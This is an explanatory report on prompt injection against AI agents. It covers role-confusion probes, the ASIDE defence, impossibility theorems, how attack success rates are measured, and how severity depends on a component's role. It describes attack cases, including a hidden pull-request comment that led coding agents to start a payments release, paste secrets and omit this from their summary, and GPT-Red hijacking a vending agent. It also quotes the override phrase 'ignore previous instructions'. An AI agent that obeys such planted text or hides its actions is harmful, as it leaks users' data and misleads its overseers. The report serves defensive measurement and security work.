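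Researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles, including user, tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to identify the role. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to real users' messages wrapped in tool markers. Across four models, the probe rated this text 76–88% likely to be a user's and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's, so the style of the text affected the rating more than the markers did.

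This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send away a file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command least resembled user text by the probe's measure, and 70% in the group where it most resembled it. In another experiment, the attacks imitated a model's own reasoning, and rephrasing the same argument in a different style cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

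Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly resist injections by recognising known attacks. This defence can also inconvenience users, since a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspect will do the same with legitimate ones. The conclusion may be too broad, because they probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a maker's largest models might distinguish roles more reliably. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a low failure rate on familiar attacks as proof that a model can identify where its text came from.

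### A separate representation for data

Labels at the edges of a message are easy to lose track of, so *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) labels every token. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation groups an embedding's numbers into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). This preserves lengths and angles, and therefore the relations among the data tokens, but "send" in an email no longer has the same numbers as "send" in an instruction. The host system decides which tokens to rotate, and an attacker cannot undo the rotation by adding text.

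Zverev and colleagues trained six small models in this way on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. The models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher at separating instructions from data than conventional versions of the same models. The average success rate of indirect attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in one test, but only from 45% to 36% in another. In a further experiment, they gave planted instructions the unrotated embeddings, and the model obeyed almost twice as often, so the rotation itself accounted for some of the improvement.

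ASIDE shows that instructions and data need not look alike to the model. It gives data tokens an unforgeable mark, but the model still has to learn to act on that mark because the mark does not enforce obedience. The method also needs to know each token's role in advance. If Ana pasted a stranger's contract into her message, the host system would have to identify the contract as data. Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single exchanges.

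### Requests that the model should follow

All of these defences work best when the model should never follow instructions in its data, as is the case for much useful work. A model can translate a leaflet or count complaints just as well if it ignores every instruction in the text, so the third premise is false for such jobs.

Many of the jobs that people want to give to agents require acting on requests in text that someone else wrote. An assistant may need to answer a question in a supplier's email, or a user may tell it to do whatever another person's last message asks. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's document.

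Knowing exactly where the text came from would settle the fifty-dollar case but not Maria's email. The assistant would know that the email came from Maria's account and that Ana had told it to help. It would still have to judge whether Ana meant her instruction to cover the unusual request in the last paragraph, which someone with Maria's password could have written. OpenAI advises users against broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. Narrower prompts help, but they also make the agent less useful.

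The argument that prompt injection is a permanent flaw rests partly on two features of today's models, which engineers could change. The models receive instructions and data through a single channel, and they have to infer which text has authority. Hines and colleagues hoped for a model with a separate channel for instructions, though they saw no straightforward way to build one with common architectures. An assistant that acts on outsiders' requests would still have to judge those requests under any architecture, because that is part of its task. The argument is therefore strongest for such assistants and much weaker for models that only process outsiders' text.

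### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two theorems from 2026 appear to settle the dispute, but both have narrower conclusions than their titles suggest.

Pant and colleagues consider models that meet three conditions. Trusted and untrusted text go through the same processing, nothing unforgeable keeps track of the source, and decisions such as tool calls come out of that same processing. They ask whether such a model can guarantee that two untrusted texts with the same meaning will always lead to the same decision. Their argument has three steps:

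1. A detector that sees only the model's internal representations cannot always tell trusted text from untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of representation never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time.
2. Untrusted text contributes to the model's decisions through attention.
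3. There are endless ways to express the same meaning, and training covers a finite number of them. Good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the next.

So training alone cannot provide a guarantee. Pant and colleagues also conclude that the model must fail on some wording, but this does not follow, because a model may correctly handle a wording it was not trained on. The property in their proof also differs somewhat from resistance to prompt injection, since a model that obeyed every planted command, however worded, would satisfy it.

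The theorem does not apply to models with enforced separation, or to systems in which an outside program decides which tool calls to allow. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they want. ASIDE models still followed about a third of the planted instructions in one test, so falling outside the theorem is not enough to make a model secure.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can simultaneously give similar rewrites to similar prompts, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. Suppose a series of prompts changes smoothly from safe to unsafe, with a danger score that rises until it reaches the limit. A wrapper that meets the first two conditions leaves every prompt below the limit unchanged. Because it must rewrite similar prompts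 similarly, it also leaves the first prompt that reaches the limit unchanged, so that prompt gets through.

The proof checker Lean has verified this theorem. But the theorem covers only a prompt exactly at the limit, which is a mild failure. Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through. They list defenses the theorem does not rule out, including better training, new architectures, filters that reject prompts and checks on the model's output.

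### Never zero, but how rare?

Neither theorem sets a minimum failure rate, so a model could lack any guarantee and still fail only once in a million attempts. The claim that current designs cannot reduce failures to zero is well supported, but the evidence largely suggests that failures can be made rare, at least for any single attempt.

Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after the hierarchy training, with bounties for success. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, and the share of tasks on which an attacker eventually succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. The per-task figures are much higher because the attackers kept trying, on average 52 times per task against the trained model. The researchers also trained a model to attack the improved version, and it became more successful during training. A determined attacker with time to experiment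 can therefore be likely to succeed even when injections are rare among the emails an assistant reads in a year.

A component can do useful work even if it can sometimes be fooled. People can be deceived too, and companies still trust them with responsible jobs such as accounting. OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it says its goal is for users to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

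The comparison has limits, however. A swindler can't practise on an exact copy of an accountant, and fooling one accountant teaches the swindler only a little about how to fool the next. An attacker can privately test wordings on a language model until one works, then send it to every company whose assistant uses that model. Employers also often require a second signature on large payments, so they don't rely on the accountant's judgement alone.

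## How susceptibility is measured

Testers measure a component's susceptibility to prompt injection by giving the model a task, planting an instruction in something it will read, and checking whether the model follows it. The percentage of attacks that succeed depends on the task, the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the definition of success, so it is almost impossible to interpret without those details.

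### Attempts and scenarios

In these tests, a scenario specifies what the user asks for, where the attacker's text appears and which harmful action the attacker wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a fake marketing email in the inbox, and succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. An attempt consists of one text from the attacker and the model's response to it.

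Testers can report the results in three ways:

- The attempt-level success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts.
- The scenario-level success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.
- Success within k attempts is the probability that an attacker with k tries at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios.

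The attempt-level success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) and the scenario-level rate (the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds) can be very different for the same test. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, on 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer's graphical interface, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios, so the attempt-level rate was 0.07% and the scenario-level rate was 14%.

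Both rates are useful to an integrator. If many strangers each send Ana's assistant one untested message, the attempt-level rate is the better guide. If one competitor keeps trying to get the company's price list, the scenario-level rate is better. But a scenario-level rate can only go up as testers add attempts, so reports need to give the number of attempts alongside it. Anthropic allowed ten attempts per scenario in its browser test and 200 in its coding tests, so the scenario counts can't be compared directly.

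### Why fifteen tries are not fifteen fresh chances

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Applying this formula to a published single-attempt rate can overstate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time. The formula gives an 8.6% chance of success within 15 attempts, but Anthropic reports 6.5%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even 0.55%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.6%, would give 7.9%.

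Treating repeated attempts as independent can overstate how often attacks succeed, and the error gets much worse with more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

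The most likely reason is that some scenarios are harder than others. If an attacker can never succeed in nine of ten scenarios, and each attempt in the tenth works 10% of the time, the average single-attempt success rate is 1%. For that rate, the formula gives a success rate of 14% within 15 attempts and 63% within 100. The true figures are 8% and 10%, because extra attempts help only in the tenth scenario.

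The same thing happens with any mixture of easy and hard scenarios. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so its average over the scenarios is never higher than its value at the average p. If the attempts within each scenario are independent, applying the formula to the average p therefore gives an upper bound.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can exceed that ceiling. The formula assumes that the fifteenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but a person who has watched fourteen attempts fail may have a good idea of what to change. Testers therefore cannot reliably calculate the success rate within k attempts from the single-attempt rate. They have to measure it, using an attacker who can learn if that is the kind they are worried about.

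### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks through a three-week public competition, which Gray Swan ran with several AI makers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models without knowing which was which. The competition had 41 scenarios, but the published rates exclude the four from the opening round.

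In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a second language model checked the answer. If an assistant hid the deadline email but mentioned some odd instructions in its summary, the attack would not have counted as a success. Success rates are therefore lower than they would be if the test looked only at the action.

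After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, a success rate of 3.2%. Participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. Using all attempts seems right, since the attempts an attacker discards are part of the effort.

Every model failed at least some of the time. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a roughly steady pace throughout, so there is no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

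A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance, so even a capable model needs to be tested for injection. The correlation between the models' attack success rates and their scores on a test of graduate-level science was −0.31, which with 13 models could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often.

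Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound accounts for the participants' knowledge but not their skill, and a more skilled attacker later had far more success in a copy of the same competition.

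#### Attacks that work on several models

Attempts in the competition were also far from independent. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Once someone finds a template like that, success in one scenario makes success in the next more likely.

Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% in tool-use scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow treats every attempt as independent, but many came from the same people reusing the same ideas in the same few scenarios. The uncertainty about how these models would do against a new group of attackers must be a good deal larger.

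Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model to see whether they carried over. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, so attacks collected from weak models are a poor test of a strong one.

An attack that succeeded against a model did not always work on that model again. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat rate was at least 50%, which was high for the competition. A single run of an attack can overstate or understate a model's susceptibility, so testers need to repeat their runs.

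### A benchmark built from the competitions

A competition is too expensive to rerun for each new model, so Gray Swan keeps the attacks that transferred well between models and replays them on each new one. The set used in the Fable 5.1 system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use. Every attack is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

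Anthropic reports these results for attacks on three of its models:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The Fable 5.1 row is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. Integrators building a mail assistant and those building an agent that clicks through websites should therefore not rely on the same overall figure. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. This comparison is a little rough because Anthropic could not tell whether the other models had extra safeguards switched on.

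The benchmark can be unfair to models that were attacked in the competitions, since participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic now leaves them out of its comparison, which allowed it to expand the benchmark from 28 scenarios and about 1,130 attacks in the July 2026 version to 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks.

On that July version, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On the next version, the same model scored 4.8%. Most of the increase probably comes from the new scenarios and attacks, though the set-up also differed, because the later test allowed Anthropic's safeguards to pass some requests to an older model. On that later version, the rate for the newer Fable 5.1 was almost 80% lower than the rate for Opus 5. Comparing it with the July figure for Opus 5 instead would make the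 reduction look like only half.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run, and anyone with access can repeat the test. It can also show whether a new model is worse than the last one. But the attacks were written before the defence, so a maker can train a model on them, or on others like them, and the score will improve even if a slightly different attack would still work.

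Nasr and colleagues argue in *The attacker moves second* (2025) that a fair test must let the attacker study a defence and then design an attack for it, as real attackers can. Their adaptive attacks got past defences that had seemed almost perfect. Dziemian and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a defence with a reported attack success rate of zero can fail against adaptive attacks. Anthropic also cites it, and warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security".

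#### The same model at 3% and at 91%

The clearest example in the Fable 5.1 system card involves Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human experts. Shade attacks coding agents in 40 scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 in all. Gray Swan had used one version for earlier system cards, then built a stronger one by training it longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions against the same models in the same scenarios.

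The results below are without the filters that Anthropic uses to catch injections. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Original Shade: attempts | Original Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 84.94% | 40 of 40 |
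| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

For Opus 5 with thinking, the attempt-level rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, about 34 times as high, although only the attacker had changed. (Anthropic's safeguards passed some of the Opus 5 requests to an older model, 57% of them in the original test, so the figures describe the service that customers get rather than Opus 5 by itself.)

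An ordinary confidence interval would not have revealed the error. If the 8,000 attempts had been independent, the 95% interval around 2.68% would have run from about 2.3% to 3.0%. That range accounts for chance variation in the sample of attempts but not for a better attacker, and nearly all of the error here came from the attacker used.

An integrator can't even assume that comparisons will hold against a stronger attacker. Against the original Shade, Opus 5 did slightly better with thinking and Sonnet 5 did slightly worse. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5 did worse with thinking and Sonnet 5 did much better. An integrator who used the original test to decide whether to turn on thinking would therefore have made the wrong choice for both models, at least against the stronger attacker. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in both tests.

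#### How well placed is this attacker?

Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade on the same 40 scenarios in which Anthropic then tested it, and Shade could fail 199 times in a scenario without anyone noticing or blocking it. Anthropic says that real attackers typically lack both advantages, because they don't know the target system and risk detection with every attempt. It regards the test as a stress test, not a forecast, but plans to use the stronger Shade as its main coding benchmark from now on.

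This is a fair reason not to tell customers that nine in ten attacks on Opus 5 will succeed. Most planted instructions on the internet come from people with no access to anything like Shade. But anyone can install a coding agent and practise attacks on it in private. That copy won't include the victim's files or the exact wording of the victim's request, but it will include the same model and much of the same software. OpenAI has published one small piece of evidence on how much the missing details protect the victim.

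The success rate measured in any test is only a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible attack, which is the one in Damianakis and Psounis's formula. The stronger version of Shade raised that lower bound for Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%.

### Training a model to attack

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that, much like a human tester, sends a prompt, looks at how the target responds, and revises. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders got better, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

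Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as part of a local file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. OpenAI says it spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this type. It uses the model only internally, because a model this good at attacks would be useful to criminals.

To test whether GPT-Red could handle scenarios outside its training, OpenAI replicated the arena from the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Human testers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. The share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds rises with the number of attempts, and software doesn't tire, so part of the gap may reflect persistence rather than skill. That distinction matters little to an integrator, since a real attacker could also automate the work. The result shows that success rates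 from a public competition are not an upper limit on what attackers can achieve.

OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated version, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Practising on an imperfect copy was enough for the attack to succeed, though the test covered only one vending machine, whose owner cooperated.

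#### What happens after training on the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red mainly to make its models more resistant. Earlier versions of GPT-Red were used to train each model since GPT-5.3, and the finished version was used to train GPT-5.6. An early version had discovered a type of direct attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. Such attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05%. OpenAI found that the added resistance did not reduce the model's general ability or increase needless refusals.

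These are large improvements, but the 0.05% may not hold against other attackers. OpenAI measured it in scenarios kept out of training, which guards against simple memorisation, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, the same attacker GPT-5.6 had trained against. The test therefore mainly shows how well GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red. Opus 5 also looked strong against an attacker that Gray Swan had been using for some time, but looked weaker against a better one. A more informative test would use an equally strong attacker that is independent of OpenAI.

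Later models seem to have continued the trend. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures, which show that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests are comparable, direct failures fell by four fifths, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% to 0.01%. Indirect attacks still succeeded far more often, at 2.87%. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

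### The rest of the agent, and the judge

The tests so far differ mainly in the attacker. The result also depends on the harness (the software that carries out the model's tool calls) and on who decides whether each attack worked. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those choices matter.

In one study, researchers gave 19 models 40 long jobs, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and combined these with 56 types of attack. The models worked in isolated computers and could issue one command at a time. The attackers' text appeared where an agent would come across it during the job, including in file names, settings files, archives and the output of other programs. Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no added defence, and attacks succeeded in 19.6% of those on average.

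That average is not much use by itself because the rates range from 3.2% to 41.9% across the 19 models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and a three-billion-parameter version of Llama alongside much newer models. Newer models did not always do better. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often mistook a planted instruction for a necessary step in the user's task and carried it out along with the rest. It completed the task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually not have noticed the attack.

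#### Two judges, two answers

Nguyen and colleagues scored every run in two ways. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge from the record of the run whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions. Separately, they ran fixed checks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password. The language model's scores averaged 19.6%, the figure given above, and the fixed checks gave 15.4%.

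For individual models, the two measures can disagree in either direction. GPT-5.4 was rated at 12.6% by the language model and 19.6% by the fixed checks, so it looks better than average on one measure and worse on the other. On 219 items, GPT-4o mini agreed only moderately with human judges (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three language models reached 0.92 on the same scale. A maker who reports a success rate should therefore describe the judge and ideally check it against people.

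#### Low rates for the wrong reason

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of resistance. Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly hit the cost limit they had set for each run, so many of its runs ended early, and an agent can't follow an instruction if the run ends before it gets there. The fixed checks gave Sonnet 4.6 a rate of 11.4%.

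Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of jobs it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. This drop is also a failure for a company that depends on its agent, but an attack success rate doesn't include it. Testers can measure it by running every job both with and without the attack, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

#### Changing the harness

Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, job and attack that had succeeded in their simple harness and replayed them in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of them (22%) succeeded again.

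Nearly four in five attacks failed in the commercial harnesses, but some of them would probably have failed in the original harness too, because the researchers picked combinations that had worked once, and attacks often fail when repeated. In the competition, many attacks failed on a second try against the same model they had beaten. To measure the effect of the commercial harnesses alone, a tester would have to replay the same combinations in the original harness and compare the results.

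Even so, the drop is too big for an integrator to apply the rates from one harness to another. The ranking of the models may also change. On this group of attacks, the baseline rate was 46.5% for GPT-4o mini and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 28% of the successful attacks on Haiku carried over to Claude Code, compared with 19% for GPT-4o mini. The Haiku figure is based on only 25 combinations.

### What zero successes can bound

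Attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in July 2026, according to The Decoder, which suggested in its headline that the model may have solved prompt injection for browsers.

A clean test puts a limit on the failure rate, but not at zero. Suppose the attacker can win in a share p of all possible scenarios, and the 129 in the test are a random sample of them. The chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)¹²⁹. For a limit at 95% confidence, the tester finds the p for which this chance is 5%:

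(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

If the true rate were above 2.3%, a clean result across all 129 scenarios would happen less than one time in twenty. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so lowering it to 0.1% would require a clean result in about 3,000 scenarios.

More attempts at the same 129 scenarios do not help much. Ten attempts at each would make 1,290, but the resulting limit of 3/1,290, or 0.2%, would apply to the rate per attempt. It would also be valid only if the attempts were independent, and the competition showed they are not.

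Small tests give imprecise estimates of susceptibility, even when some attacks succeed. Fable 5.1 failed in 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios, which is compatible with a true scenario-level failure rate between about 4% and 40%, by a standard method for small samples. Opus 5 failed in one of the same 14 scenarios. These results are not enough to determine which model is more resistant.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the scenarios are a random sample. There is no list of all possible scenarios to draw from. The maker, or a company working for it, invents the scenarios and chooses the attacks, so the 2.3% applies only to scenarios and attacks of the same kind from the same source, and not to new attacks invented later.

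For the later Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested several models in 110 browser scenarios, using attacks that its testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 5 failed in seven scenarios without Anthropic's added safeguards and in none with them. The July result of zero was for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, which normally includes safeguards, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But the July figure would not have applied to an integrator who used the model without safeguards in its own browser agent.

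Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be another example. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, consists of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on real ones. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding such attacks, and the claim may partly reflect how few benchmarks anyone has run on so new a model. If the claim is right, though, the model resisted the attacks in every other known benchmark it was tested on, but not all of those in *FrontierBreach*.

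## How a component's role sets the severity

The same attack success rate can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on the component's job. A model that only writes summaries will give the user an odd summary if it follows an injected instruction in a supplier's email. The same mistake could take the company's web shop offline if the model can publish changes to it.

### Four factors

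The severity of a component's susceptibility is the harm to expect from prompt injection when the component works in a particular role. It depends on four factors:

1. Exposure is how often hostile content reaches the component.
2. Susceptibility is how often the component follows that content.
3. Reach is what the component can then read, change or cause.
4. Recovery is whether somebody notices the result and can undo it.

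A rough formula combines them:

expected harm per year = A × s × H × (1 − c)

Here A is the number of hostile items that arrive in a year, and s is the share the component follows. H is the damage from one successful injection if nobody intervenes, and c is the share of that damage people prevent or reverse. Security teams often use "severity" for H alone, but a component with a small H can still do a lot of damage if A is large.

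The maker controls only s, while the integrator influences the rest. The factors also affect each other. A component with more reach is a more attractive target, so it will probably face more and better attacks, and better attacks raise s.

One setting can change a flaw's severity while the model stays the same. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let any other browser extension forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The forged click gives an attacker use of the same agent that a prompt injection would target, though it isn't itself prompt injection. Manifold Security, which published the flaw, rated it high by default and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because Claude then reads the data silently.

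### How much hostile text is out there

The best evidence on exposure comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After they removed tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

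At that rate, an assistant reading 1,000 random pages a day would come across an injection about once every four months. Most of these injections would do little damage. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers.

| Apparent goal | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
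| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

(Some injections have more than one goal, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

Website operators put most of these instructions on their own pages, and the usual target is a program that copies content in bulk. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to steal anything from the system that read them.

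Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance with the injections reached 8% for smaller models when they received a page as plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Converting web pages to plain text, which an integrator might regard as a formatting choice, therefore seems to affect how often models comply with injections.

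The count is probably too low because a search for known phrases misses attacks that avoid them. In another way it is probably too high, because about half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends ahead of the page and many assistants probably never put in the context window.

The bigger limitation is that a web archive doesn't include email. Someone who wants the furniture company's price list will write to the company, so Ana's assistant could encounter hostile text far more often than the archive's rate of one page in 124,000, or never. A CV screener is more exposed because every applicant wants a particular result. The study found 48 injections promoting job candidates, but it covered only public pages.

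Some attackers are also more serious than those behind the average web page injection. Microsoft describes an unknown actor who hid instructions in requests to an AI bot on a copy of a large open-source documentation project. The bot could search the project's files, read them and propose changes. Microsoft believes the actor was testing which wordings worked before disclosing or exploiting them. This actor adds little to a count of injections, but may pose more of a threat than thousands of requests for random numbers.

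### A code review that reached another project

In July 2026 Manifold Security demonstrated how much a coding agent can access when it works with someone else's permissions. The demonstration involved Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where teams store code, review changes and release software. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which contains the change and a description, and a colleague reviews it. A Microsoft connector lets the reviewer's AI agent use the service with the reviewer's credentials.

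According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), a blog post from the security company Secure.com, Manifold researcher Francisco Rosales put instructions in a comment inside a pull request's description. Browsers don't display this type of comment, but the connector passed it to the agent in full. When a reviewer asked the agent to look at the pull request, it approved the change and started a release in a separate payments project. It then opened an internal page of secrets and pasted the contents into a comment that the attacker could read. The attack worked on two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

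The attacker had no access to the payments project, but the reviewer did. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also emphasises that the agent reaches sensitive data through the developer's permissions. Reviewers tend to be senior people who can open many projects. If a junior colleague with access to only one project had asked for the same review, the agent could not have started the release or opened the page. So even with the same model, tools and attack, the severity depended partly on who was using the agent.

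Microsoft's connector used spotlighting, a safeguard that marks untrusted text as data, on wiki pages and release process output, but not on pull request descriptions. Testing the connector with attacks planted only in wiki pages would not have shown that pull request descriptions lacked this protection.

Recovery would also have been difficult. The reviewer could not see the instructions, which told the agent to leave its actions out of the summary. An attentive reviewer might still have noticed the secrets pasted on the pull request. The logs would have helped less. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment ministry, warns that Azure DevOps records an agent's actions under the human user's identity. An investigator might therefore start by asking why the reviewer had released the payments software. Deleting the comment would not undo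 the theft, and the company would have to replace every password on the page.

The demonstration shows what a hijacked agent can do but doesn't measure how often an attacker can hijack one. When Secure.com published its post on July 22, Microsoft had acknowledged Manifold's report but had not released a fix.

### The lethal trifecta

An integrator can check one kind of reach without any numbers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

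- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

Ana's assistant has all three, because it can search the company's files, read outsiders' emails and send messages. The third is easy to overlook in other systems. An agent can also leak stolen data by including it in the address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks.

Willison worries most about users who combine tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files and another may fetch web pages, and neither supplier can protect a user who connects both. A single package can also contain the whole combination. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* includes an attack on GitHub's official connector that used a message in a public project, where anyone could post. When the project's owner asked an agent to look at such messages, the agent published the names of the owner's private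 projects.

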